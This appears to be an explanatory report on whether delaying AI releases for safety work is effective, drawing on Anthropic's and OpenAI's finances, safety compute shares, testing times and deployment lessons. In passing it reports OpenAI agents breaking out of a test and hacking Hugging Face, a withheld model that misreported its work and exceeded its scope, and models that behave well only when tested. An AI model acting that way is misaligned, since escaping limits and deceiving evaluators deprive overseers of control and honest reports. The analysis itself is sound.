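# Delaying the commercial release of AI to do safety work first: whether it is effective

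## What is delayed, and what would count as success

AI developers choose when to commercialise a model, meaning when to offer it to paying customers, directly or inside products. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both sell access to frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest general capability of their time. Some researchers and executives think a developer should delay commercialisation and do safety work first. Others think early sales make AI safer, because they fund research and because customers find faults that the developer's own staff would have missed.

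Much of the safety work concerns alignment, which means making a model pursue what its developers and users intend. The rest is mostly about preventing people from misusing or stealing a model. A delay gives more time for this work, but how much the extra time helps depends first on which step the developer delays.

### The stages of a model's life

Developers need compute, the chips and running time used to train, study and serve models. More compute improves models fairly predictably. *Core views on AI safety* (Anthropic, 2023) attributes most of the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two early OpenAI models, to a roughly 250-fold increase in compute. Compute is also expensive. Perrigo, in *Inside Anthropic*, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated that Claude 3 cost between $30 million and $300 million to train, and predicted a cost of about $1 billion for frontier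 models trained in 2024.

In pretraining, the developer trains a neural network on huge amounts of raw text, which gives it general knowledge and an ability to imitate many kinds of speaker. Post-training is shorter and shapes how the model behaves. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or rate the model's answers and further training makes the kinds of answer they preferred more likely. This makes a model both safer and easier to sell. Anthropic acknowledged that people in AI safety often debate whether developing the method was "really" safety research (its own answer is yes). Anyone who tries to count the safety work a company did during a delay will have the same difficulty deciding what qualifies.

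Developers also test the model, partly by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make it fail, for example by coaxing it into offensive or dangerous answers. Tests can expose faults, but Singh points out in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that they cannot prove that no serious fault remains. So somebody has to decide when to stop testing.

Internal deployment is when the developer's staff use the model for their work, including research on the next model. It begins after testing, or sometimes before testing ends. Limited release gives the model only to selected outside organisations, and general release makes it available to any customer or to the public. A hold is a deliberate delay at any one of these stages, and its effects differ a good deal from stage to stage.

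| Where the hold falls | What it puts off | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The more capable model itself, and every later stage | Sale and internal use of existing models |
| Post-training | A model that behaves well enough to use | The risk that someone steals the powerful, unfinished model |
| Testing | Any use of the model for ordinary work | Study of the model by safety staff |
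| Internal deployment | The model's help in building its successor | Further testing, and sale of older models |
| Limited release | Outside organisations' use of the model, for defence or for finding faults | Internal deployment |
| General release | Revenue from the model, and both misuse by the wider public and learning from it | Internal deployment, and limited release where it has begun |

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell slightly short in staying within its scope and authorization and in how it reported its work to the user. The hold applied to general release, and the rest of OpenAI's business continued. The company had added two other models to the same family the week before,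 according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, and a spokesperson promised more soon. Jain also said that the company sets an "extremely high bar" when it ships a model to users. That suggests, though Jain did not quite say so, that a model may be good enough for OpenAI's own staff before it is good enough for customers.

Two months later Anthropic delayed an earlier stage, the pretraining of its next Claude model, by at least six weeks, without affecting the models already on sale (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). News coverage does not always distinguish the stages. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* described the same announcement as a pause in general release as well, while the headline of ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of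 its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) mentions only training.

### The case for selling early

OpenAI began as a nonprofit but turned to outside investors to pay for compute. In March 2019, it announced that it would need to invest billions of dollars in the coming years and was setting up a company whose first investors could earn up to 100 times their stake (OpenAI, 2019). Any returns above that cap would go to the nonprofit, which kept control. OpenAI then had about 100 people and was not yet making commercial products. It hoped to work out how to earn a return only after creating safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for AI systems generally smarter than humans.

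OpenAI had a commercial partner within about four months. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for commercialising any technology short of AGI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chairman and chief technology officer, said that licensing was meant to fund building AGI, and that OpenAI would refuse to license a technology if doing so conflicted with its mission.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) added an argument about knowledge to this one about money. It is the best short defence of iterative deployment, the practice of releasing successive models in small steps so that developers and society learn from each. It argues that most expert predictions about AI have been wrong, so a developer who plans in private is likely to prepare for the wrong problems. Releasing weaker models first reveals the real problems while the stakes are low. It also lets the public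 and governments experience the technology before they have to regulate it and adapt the economy to it. A gradual arrival of AGI gives society many chances to get it right, whereas a sudden one might give it only one. OpenAI also wrote that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, and that separating safety from capability was a false dichotomy.

OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted. The harms it named were malicious users, social and economic disruption, and the acceleration of an unsafe race. It gave no measure for telling whether the balance had shifted. Its argument also supports what a company with products to sell would want to do anyway. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a good reason to look for evidence from outside the company.

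### The case for safety work first

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote its 2019 announcement. In June 2024 he and two co-founders started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) on the opposite plan. Superintelligence means AI that surpasses human intellect across a broad range of tasks. In its founding statement, SSI promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", with no product cycles to distract its staff and a business model that would shield safety work from short-term commercial pressure. Hetzner (2024) noted that it was unclear how the company would pay its bills, though investors have funded it so far.

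SSI planned to develop AI without selling products along the way, but it did not promise to go slowly. It planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead of them.

SSI asserted more than it argued in its founding statement, which is only a few paragraphs long, so the rest of the case has to come from other sources. The most important premise is that experience with weak models may mislead developers about strong ones. Anthropic warned in 2023 that some problems might appear only once AI systems are smart enough to understand their place in the world and deceive people, and that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. If so, a company that had sold ten harmless models would know rather little about whether the eleventh was safe. Products also take up staff time, and a successful launch can set off a race between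 companies.

This sort of caution is not unusual. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) lists technologies with substantial economic value that seem to have been developed or adopted far more slowly than they could have been because of worries about safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food and much medical research. She guesses that the economic forces behind new technology are weaker than people commonly think.

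Much of the disagreement between OpenAI's 2023 position and SSI's is factual and concerns how closely the faults of present models resemble those of later, more capable ones. If the resemblance is close, a developer can learn about later faults from a huge number of customers at little expense. If it is loose, a clean record in the market could be falsely reassuring. But a developer without customers has to guess which faults to look for.

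Sutskever seems to have taken this point seriously. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Marketing AI Institute, he said that even on the "straight shot" plan "you would still do a gradual release". In July 2026, however, SSI and NVIDIA (2026) still described SSI as a lab with one goal and one product.

### Most positions are mixtures

Anthropic's 2023 document is the clearest example of a position in between. Anthropic argued that safety researchers need frontier models, since large models differ in kind from small ones and some safety methods only work on large ones. The company had to weigh the risk that building such models for safety research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology against the risk that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. It based the timing of deployment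 on how Claude compared with other models, keeping the first version for safety research and beginning to deploy it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether alignment is easy, difficult but solvable, or practically impossible, and the value of a delay depends on which is true. If existing methods are already nearly sufficient, a few extra months of safety work add little. If alignment is difficult but solvable, the same months could matter a great deal. If it is practically impossible, a delay of a few months would not make a very advanced model safe to release, and the most useful thing researchers could produce in that time would be evidence strong enough to persuade others to stop. Anthropic also wrote that signs of the bad situations might be sudden and hard to spot.

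OpenAI's position is also mixed. Its *AI progress and recommendations* raises the possibility that the whole field should slow down to study systems close to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves its successors without human intervention. *Built for broad benefit* supports coordinated action to slow frontier development "when needed", but also lists an automated AI researcher among the company's three main goals.

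Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes a tension in Anthropic's approach, which is that a leading company can pull others towards better practice but also accelerates the field by being ahead. He writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. This is a chief executive's account of his own company's restraint, so each case needs checking.

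Not every lab that sells nothing is practising safety-first pacing (letting the state of safety work set the date of the next stage). Singh cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 new research labs founded over two years, of which fewer than 35 per cent had released a commercial offering. Some of them put long-term research ahead of early revenue.

### Four tests of effectiveness

Grace distinguishes several things people mean by slowing AI down: reducing the general speed of progress, moving effort from riskier work to other work, and halting some kinds of work until there is strong confidence in their safety. Delaying a product's release may do none of these, because a developer can keep a finished model off the market while training the next one at full speed. Knowing only that a release was delayed therefore tells us very little, and judging the delay requires answering four questions.

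1. Did the developer do useful safety work in the time it gained? Moving staff is only an input. Rojas reports that Anthropic reassigned more than 100 technical employees during its training delay, which is evidence of effort. Evidence of success would be a repaired fault, a better test or a method that other developers could use. The work also has to be additional, since some of it might have happened without any delay.

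2. Did the delay reduce harm? The comparison is with the harm that an earlier date would have brought. A better-behaved model at release counts in favour of the delay. Against it count any harms that the model could have helped people to prevent in the meantime, and any faults that only wide use would have brought to light.

3. Did rivals cancel the gain? This depends heavily on the lead, the months a rival would need to reach the leader's present capability. Suppose a developer with a three-month lead holds a model for six weeks, and rivals keep their pace and release as soon as they can. The public then meets the new capability six weeks later than it would have. With a lead of two weeks, a rival's equivalent is on sale for the last four weeks of the hold, and the world has gained a fortnight. The held model may still be safer for the extra work. Partial cancellation is the likely case,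 and Grace criticises the habit of treating any pressure that is not zero as if it were irresistible.

4. What did the delay cost? Lost revenue is the obvious item. Customers also go without something useful, the developer learns less from use, and a company that falls behind may lose its influence over how others behave. Some of these costs return as safety costs, because revenue pays for safety research too.

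A single delay can succeed by one measure and fail by another. Perrigo reports that Anthropic withheld its first Claude in 2022 and continued internal safety testing, but that OpenAI launched ChatGPT some three months later, a race began anyway, and the choice probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei suspected that the choice had been right, but called it "not totally clear-cut".

### Why no lab offers a controlled comparison

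A proper experiment would take a large number of similar developers, randomly pick some to delay their models, and compare the results. Nobody can run this experiment because there are only a handful of frontier developers, and they differ in money, staff, products and how capable their models are at any given date.

Developers also choose which models to delay, and they have most reason to delay the ones that worry them. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, because it had found a problem with the model. Comparing delayed models with the rest could therefore make delay look harmful even if it helped, because the delayed models may have had more problems to begin with.

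Delays are also hard to evaluate because developers affect each other. One company's launch or delay can change what every other company does, so no rival can serve as an untouched control the way placebo patients do in a drug trial. According to Perrigo, the launch of ChatGPT set off a frenzy of investment and also alerted regulators to the dangers of advanced AI. No one can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had waited another year.

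The worst harms that delay is meant to prevent have not happened, so it is hard to tell whether delay works. If no catastrophe follows a delay, the delay may have prevented one, or there may never have been any danger. SSI comes closest to a pure case of doing safety work before selling a product, but its research was still closely guarded in July 2026, so outsiders have no record of its models in use to compare with those of OpenAI or Anthropic.

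Researchers can run controlled comparisons on a smaller scale by training two copies of a model, giving one safety training earlier than the other, and measuring the difference. They cannot rerun a company's history with and without a delay, so the best available method for real delays is to examine each case separately, establish which stage the developer delayed and for how long, and look for evidence on each of the four questions from sources other than the developer.

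## How product revenue pays for research and shapes its priorities

Anthropic had to disclose its finances to sell shares to the public, which it did on 19 November 2026. Outsiders can therefore see in some detail how money moves through one frontier developer, from customers and investors to compute and staff. OpenAI is still private and discloses much less.

### Where the money comes from

A developer that sells models gets money from customers, and also from investors who see its sales growing. Anthropic has so far received much more from investors. It had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*, which draws on the company's updated filing. Revenue for all of 2025 was just under $4.6 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic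 warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

| Anthropic | 2025 | January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | just under $4.6 billion | $33.2 billion |
| Operating costs | $12.65 billion | $34.5 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure, within those costs | $7.33 billion | $18.8 billion |
| Operating loss | about $8 billion | $1.26 billion |
| Revenue as a share of operating costs | about 36% | about 96% |

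American securities rules require a company that lists its shares to provide audited annual accounts, but they allow unaudited figures for part of a year. The 2025 column should therefore be based on audited accounts (the newspaper's figures came from a draft that Reuters had seen), but the 2026 column may be based on unaudited figures.

Customers covered only about a third of Anthropic's spending in 2025, but nearly all of it in 2026. This is decent evidence that sales can pay for research on a scale that few other sources could match. It is weaker than it looks because some of the spending would not exist without those customers, and the compute totals combine the compute for answering their requests with the compute for training.

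Fast growth is also expensive. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter but had an operating loss in the third, when revenue reached $17 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, links the loss to computing capacity that Anthropic rented on short contracts, which cost far more than its multi-year deals.

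Some headlines reported a much larger figure, Anthropic's net loss of $104 billion for the nine months. About $94 billion of that was an accounting loss rather than money Anthropic spent. It came from a rise in the value of notes and other instruments, most of them convertible into Anthropic shares, as the company became more valuable.

Anthropic has spent rather little of what investors gave it, which is one of the main findings of *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's close reading of the prospectus. At the end of September, the company held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. That would cover more than seven quarters of operating costs at the third quarter's rate with no revenue, so Anthropic can afford a six-week delay.

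The financial strain comes later, because Anthropic has signed purchase and lease contracts worth about $895 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure. About $70 billion falls due within a year of September 2026, and about half of the total by the end of 2030. The share sale would cover only a small part of this. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic offered 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, which would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion before fees. The rest has to come from future customers or from future investors, who will mostly judge the company by its sales to customers.

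Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) near $70 billion in late September 2026. This figure calls for caution because OpenAI, as a private company, does not have to publish audited accounts. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* reports that Brockman, OpenAI's president, confirmed a 20 per cent rise in its run rate during July alone. A run rate is also scaled up from recent sales, so one good month does not show what the company will earn in a year. OpenAI also raised $122 billion from investors in 2026, much of it for infrastructure, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*.

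### How products compete with research

Anthropic rents or buys several makes of chip, manages them as one pool, and assigns them wherever it thinks they will be most productive. A chip used for an hour to answer customers' questions could have been used to train the next model or run a safety experiment instead. Revenue from customers pays for more chips, but serving those customers also takes up part of the pool.

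Brockman described this competition for compute at OpenAI in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, an interview with Kantrowitz. The company had dropped video generation and ranked its possible products, with a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems at the top. He expected OpenAI to lack enough compute even for those two. He was discussing choices among products, so the interview is not evidence of how safety research fares. But a developer without enough compute for its top two products could obviously use any compute that a safety team requests for those products instead. Brockman also thinks the lab with the most compute will win, which makes compute harder to give up.

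Anthropic acknowledged the same trade-off to investors in its draft prospectus. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, the company wrote that it must divide limited funds among computing power, expensive staff and safety. It called safety work "resource-intensive", said the returns were unclear, and did not say how much it spends on that work.

Amodei has argued that commercial and safety goals mostly align. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports him saying that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, and that avoiding disaster also requires such models. This is probably right for faults that a customer can see. A bank will notice if its coding assistant deletes files, and it can switch to another provider. Anthropic has good reason to listen to its customers, because two without long-term contracts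 supplied nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025.

Other faults are much harder for a customer to see. Anthropic told investors that models may be aware they are being tested, and that this creates a "significant limitation" on its ability to assess their safety. A model that behaved well only during tests could satisfy customers for years. The commercial case for working on this problem is much weaker, because customers won't reward a developer for solving it or punish one for ignoring it, at least until something goes badly wrong. So sales are likely to steer safety research towards reliability, resistance to misuse and data security, and away from faults that matter mainly in later models.

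### What a delay costs a company that sells

More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the quarter before its filing came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A six-month hold would not necessarily lose that much, because many customers move to the newest version when it appears and would have gone on paying for the old one. But older models lose value quickly. OpenAI cut its prices fivefold in July 2026, Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by 20 per cent in September, and freely downloadable models trail closed ones by only about four months.

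Anthropic's revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed and would continue during a delay. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the company's warning that slower growth than expected could strain its cash and raise the risk of default under its financing agreements. Delaying a general release therefore costs a developer more once it has signed large compute contracts. Developers sign these contracts in expectation of future sales, so one that has committed several hundred billion dollars has less freedom to wait than one that has made no such commitments.

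In its prospectus, Anthropic listed its safety measures among the risks to investors because they "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors that do not adopt similar constraints". It also warned that it cannot guarantee it will correctly judge whether a model is safe enough to release, and that managing safety badly could harm its brand and results. Investors cannot tell from the prospectus which risk is larger.

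Anthropic's own use of its models makes the timing harder still. Mowshowitz interprets "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, as the core of the business plan, and reports Anthropic's claim that it will lose to rivals without it. Anthropic also warned investors that AI-assisted research might advance capabilities faster than the company can develop safety measures to match, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic's IPO Reality Check*. It warned too that new models might inherit faults from the models that helped to build them, and might arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. David Hsu, who studies technology and entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace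 safety.

Anthropic's ordinary shareholders cannot just vote for faster releases. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. A company that the seven co-founders control holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake, generally elects a majority of the board. This structure protects the founders from impatient shareholders, but compute bills and their own wish to win can still push them to release sooner.

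Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. That now looks too strong, because soon after the listing Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model without waiting for its rivals. Scripps News reports that Amodei wrote in an essay that setbacks in launching models had led to "costly delays". Anthropic's market value reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading and had settled at around $1.3 trillion by the time of the essay. AI shares fell more widely over that period, so nobody can say how much of the drop, if any, was a reaction to Anthropic's safety work.

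### The size of the safety budget and its share

Suppose one lab spends 30 per cent of its $2 billion annual budget on safety, which is $0.6 billion, and $1.4 billion on everything else. Another lab, with successful products, spends only 3 per cent of its $40 billion budget on safety, which is $1.2 billion, and $38.8 billion on everything else. The larger lab spends twice as much on safety, but only 3 cents for each dollar of other spending, compared with 43 cents at the smaller lab.

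Defenders of early sales point to the doubled budget. A lab's other spending doesn't change what an experiment costs or whether a finding about how models deceive their testers is true. Some safety research also requires a frontier model, which the small lab may not be able to afford.

Critics care more about the ratio of safety spending to other spending, because the other spending makes the problem harder. Suppose for simplicity that all the other spending goes on capability, and that some dangerous ability takes $38.8 billion of it to reach. The large lab gets there in one year, having spent $1.2 billion on safety. The small lab takes almost 28 years, having spent about $16.6 billion on safety. In general, a lab that spends *s* a year on safety and *c* a year on capability will reach an ability that costs *K* after *K/c* years, having spent *sK/c* on safety. For a given *K*, that total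 depends only on the ratio of *s* to *c*.

That calculation assumes that the lab's own spending determines when the dangerous ability arrives. If rivals will reach it in a year whatever this lab does, the small lab will have spent $0.6 billion on safety by then and the large one $1.2 billion, so the larger budget is better. Whether the size of a safety budget matters more than its share of total spending therefore depends largely on how much one lab's spending brings the date forward, either directly or by spurring rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the few companies at the frontier, so their spending must have some effect on the date, and the answer for them lies between the two calculations.

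The example also slightly overstates the critics' case, because much of a commercial lab's spending serves existing customers and does not directly advance capability. If half of the $38.8 billion went to advancing capability, the large lab would be spending 6 cents on safety for each dollar of capability work. On the other hand, doubling a safety budget rarely doubles the results, since good researchers are scarce and the best ideas tend to get funded first.

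Delaying pretraining raises the ratio of safety spending to capability spending, because capability spending falls for a while and safety spending can continue. Delaying general release does not reduce capability spending, at least at first, and it lowers the income that pays for both.

### The shares that developers have disclosed

OpenAI made the best-known promise. In July 2023 it set up a Superalignment team under Sutskever and Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. It pledged the effort 20 per cent of the compute it had secured to date. The pledge did not cover compute acquired later, and OpenAI was buying more very quickly. If its total grew tenfold, the pledged amount would be only 2 per cent of it.

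Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had never fulfilled its pledge to the team and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Sutskever and Leike left that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team, saying it would integrate the work across its research. The pledge had no published schedule and no outside auditor, so nobody outside the company could tell whether OpenAI was keeping it.

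The figures from 2026 are more modest, and each measures something different.

| Developer and date | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 | 20% | A pledge, over four years, from compute secured by then |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | about 6% | Safety's part of the compute used for AI research in one sample week |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | about 20% | Extra compute that new safety monitoring requires |
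| OpenAI, September 2026 | 5% to 10% | Compute moved from training to safety work, including monitoring |

The 6 per cent that Hindustan Times reports for Anthropic comes closest to measuring safety's share of research. But it covers only one week and excludes the compute that serves customers, so safety's share of all Anthropic's compute was probably lower. It also doesn't cover staff. The hundred or more technical people Anthropic later moved to safety work equal roughly 2 per cent of the approximately 5,300 employees it had at the end of September.

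OpenAI's August figure of about 20 per cent, reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026), is the extra compute used to monitor models while they run. Monitoring can catch a dangerous action, but it is not research, and a company could spend heavily on it without learning how to make its next model behave better.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave the September figure to MIT Technology Review. According to a summary of the interview in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), he said that the company had shifted between 5 and 10 per cent of its computing resources from training towards safety work, and that it now monitors all training runs. Safety's current share cannot be calculated from this shift without knowing what share it had before. Because the shift includes monitoring, some of it may be the same compute that OpenAI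 counted in August.

All of these figures come from the companies themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic published the three 2026 figures only after July of that year, when it emerged that OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. That accident seems to have led OpenAI to move more compute to safety work in two months than the formal pledge had in ten.

### Whether sales pressure shortens safety work

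The direct testimony is mostly about OpenAI. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had at times struggled for compute. He knew the work first-hand because he had led it, but he had also just lost an argument with the company's leaders, and he joined Anthropic, a competitor, within weeks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not dispute the substance at the time and replied that there was a lot more to do. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b* gives a similar account of Sutskever's departure, reporting that the turn towards products after ChatGPT's success left his team with fewer resources for studying advanced risks.

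In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to evaluate its newest models, down from months previously. The newspaper's sources attributed the change to competition. Testers had about six months with GPT-4 before its launch in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Some testers had less than a week to evaluate o3, which was then close to release.

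OpenAI answered that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and that it struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This is partly reasonable, since a test that once took a person a week may now take a computer an hour, so fewer days of testing need not mean less testing. But automation mainly speeds up tests that people have already thought of. If the GPT-4 tester was right, people found some of the worst problems by exploring a model for weeks, and a faster test suite cannot easily replace that.

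More recent evidence is mixed. According to *Media Monitor*, the New York Times reported that months before the Hugging Face hack, employees had warned OpenAI's executives, including Brockman, that the company was not properly monitoring its models during training. This looks like neglected safety work, though training happens some time before a model is sold, and the report does not show that a product deadline was the cause. Since then OpenAI has held back GPT-6.1 Astra and paused some training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model now needs a safety review before it advances to the next stage, and that the company's requirements "slow the pace of model releases". Chen said that OpenAI would not put itself far behind the frontier.

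Independent ratings don't settle whether sales harm safety. In its December 2025 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants stricter control of AI, gave its highest grades to Anthropic and OpenAI (both C+) and Google DeepMind (C). No company scored above a D on preparing for existential risks. The biggest sellers got the best grades, which might suggest that sales do no harm, or only that successful companies can afford more policies and more staff to write them. The grades also cover many things besides testing time, and they predate the accidents of 2026.

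Commercial pressure probably reduced safety work at OpenAI in 2024 and 2025. Different people, some with first-hand knowledge, describe the same effect. Their accounts do not establish how much of the pressure came from wanting revenue and how much from fear of being beaten by a rival, which a lab with no products could feel just as strongly. They also do not show that the missing weeks of testing let through a particular fault that later hurt someone.

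### Funding research without products

SSI is the main test of whether a lab can avoid this pressure by selling nothing. It has found investors easily, raising $1 billion in September 2024 and about $2 billion more in early 2025. The second round valued it at $30 billion, when it had roughly 20 employees and had said it would release no product before superintelligence. By August 2026 it had raised $7 billion and employed more than 50 people, according to Globes.

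Part of that money came from Nvidia, a supplier that makes most of the chips used for AI. It invested in July 2026 after getting what the two companies called "rare access" to SSI's research, and they expected the deal to increase SSI's compute tenfold. They didn't disclose the amount, but Globes estimates it at about $5 billion and thinks much of it will probably return to Nvidia as payment for chips.

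Seven billion dollars is a lot for 50 people, but it would have paid Anthropic's operating costs for only about five weeks in the third quarter of 2026. In his November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever argued that such comparisons are misleading because the larger companies spend much of their compute on serving customers and much of their staff's time on sales and product features. He said the amount left for research differs much less between them and SSI. His point is fair for research budgets, and the Anthropic figures are at least consistent with it. It applies less well to pretraining a frontier model, which is a single large expense.

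Having no products has not freed SSI from investor pressure. Globes reports estimates that some investors are pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a launch. One investor, Gavin Baker of the fund Atreides, said in late August 2026 that SSI intended to launch its first language model by early the following week. At that point, the only public evidence for a model was his forecast and rumours of private testing. Uri Eliabayev, an AI consultant, told Globes that there was no proof yet that SSI's model would be more secure, and that it might change in unexpected ways because it reportedly keeps learning during use.

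SSI's position has also changed. Early in 2025 it was promising no release before superintelligence, but by November Sutskever expected a gradual release even on the direct path. He told Patel that people need to see powerful AI to understand it. Pressure from impatient investors would also favor a gradual release, and the two motives are hard to tell apart from outside. When Patel asked how SSI would make money, Sutskever said that it was focusing on research and that the answer would reveal itself.

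DeepMind, the London lab that Google bought in 2014, operated without outside customers for much longer. Its published accounts show a loss of £477 million for 2019, the year its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. It reported its first profit for 2020, with revenue mostly from other companies in the same group. During those years it produced AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It also kept a safety team, and it did all this without having to sell anything to the public.

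Google's funding sheltered DeepMind from commercial pressure for nearly a decade, but DeepMind lost much of that protection when ChatGPT, a rival's product, threatened Google. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind had spent years seeking more independence, partly so that no single company would control powerful AI, and that Google had ended the talks. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab, Google Brain, to speed up its work. The combined lab now builds the Gemini models that Google sells.

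## What developers learn from releasing a model

The other main argument for early release is that developers learn from seeing how customers use their models. Investors or a parent company can replace revenue from customers, as they did for SSI and DeepMind, but this knowledge is harder to replace. The argument applies even to a lab that never needs to earn anything.

### How use produces safety knowledge

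Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice about mixing two medicines, but only when someone asks in Portuguese near the end of a long conversation. The developer's testers probably won't try that combination, but among millions of users somebody will. That person may complain, or software that scans conversations may flag the answer. The developer can then look for similar conversations to learn how common the fault is and what triggers it. It can sometimes reduce the fault within hours by changing the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before every conversation. A lasting fix usually takes more training. The developer can also turn the bad conversations into a test for later models, so that the fault is less likely to return.

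Developers can fail to learn from a release for several reasons. People rarely complain about an answer they enjoyed. Some harm happens long after the conversation, where the developer cannot see it. A company can also receive useful reports and ignore them. The developer therefore needs good monitoring and staff with time to act on what they find, in addition to a lot of customers.

### What a clean test record leaves unknown

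Customers send a model far more queries than testers can. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day.

If a model has a probability *p* of failing in any one conversation, the chance that it gets through *n* independent conversations without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. A developer that sees no failures in *n* conversations can therefore put a 95 per cent upper bound of about 3/*n* on the true failure rate.

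A million trials without a failure give an upper bound of 3 in a million on the failure rate. A model at that bound would fail about 3,000 times in a billion conversations. The true number may be much lower, or zero, but the trials cannot rule out 3,000. Lowering the bound to one failure per billion conversations would take three billion trials without a failure.

The rule also holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. A million variations on the same few questions provide much less evidence than a million independent trials. If customers use the model in ways the testers didn't anticipate, the true failure rate can be well above the bound.

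Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, found a way to learn more from a small test. For each question, they estimated the probability *p* that the model would produce a forbidden answer, rather than recording only whether it did. This probability was often tiny but not zero, even for questions the model nearly always refused. If the riskiest of *n* questions has probability *p*, then −log(−log *p*) rises roughly in a straight line with log *n*. They fitted the line to the ten riskiest questions in a small test and extended it to predict the highest probability among a much larger number of questions.

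When 900 questions were used to forecast the worst risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts are useful because they can warn a developer about failures that have not yet happened. But the method only works for types of failure that somebody has already defined, and it assumes that the test questions come from the same mix as the real ones. It cannot reveal that customers are using the model for something unexpected.

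### Misuse that OpenAI had not expected

In June 2020, OpenAI began giving outside developers access to GPT-3 through an API, which let them build software on top of the model. The company had studied for years how propagandists might use such models, and it wrote its first rules mainly with misleading political content and malicious code in mind. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), it then stopped hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies.

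OpenAI limited the length of the model's answers because earlier propagandists had written long articles by hand. In a pilot study, the limits had little effect on how often users broke the rules, and the company came to think that short posts might be the greater danger. It also found that academic tests often failed to reflect the misuse it was seeing. It built its own software to detect hateful, violent and other prohibited content, which it also used to filter the training data of later models.

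This is good evidence that experts can misjudge which kinds of misuse will be common. It is weaker evidence about which kinds do the most harm, because OpenAI could count only the misuse it caught, and a competent propagandist is probably harder to catch than a spammer. OpenAI also learned much of this while access was still restricted. GPT-3 began as a private trial, and OpenAI dropped its API's waiting list only shortly before publishing these lessons in March 2022.

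### The flattering update to GPT-4o

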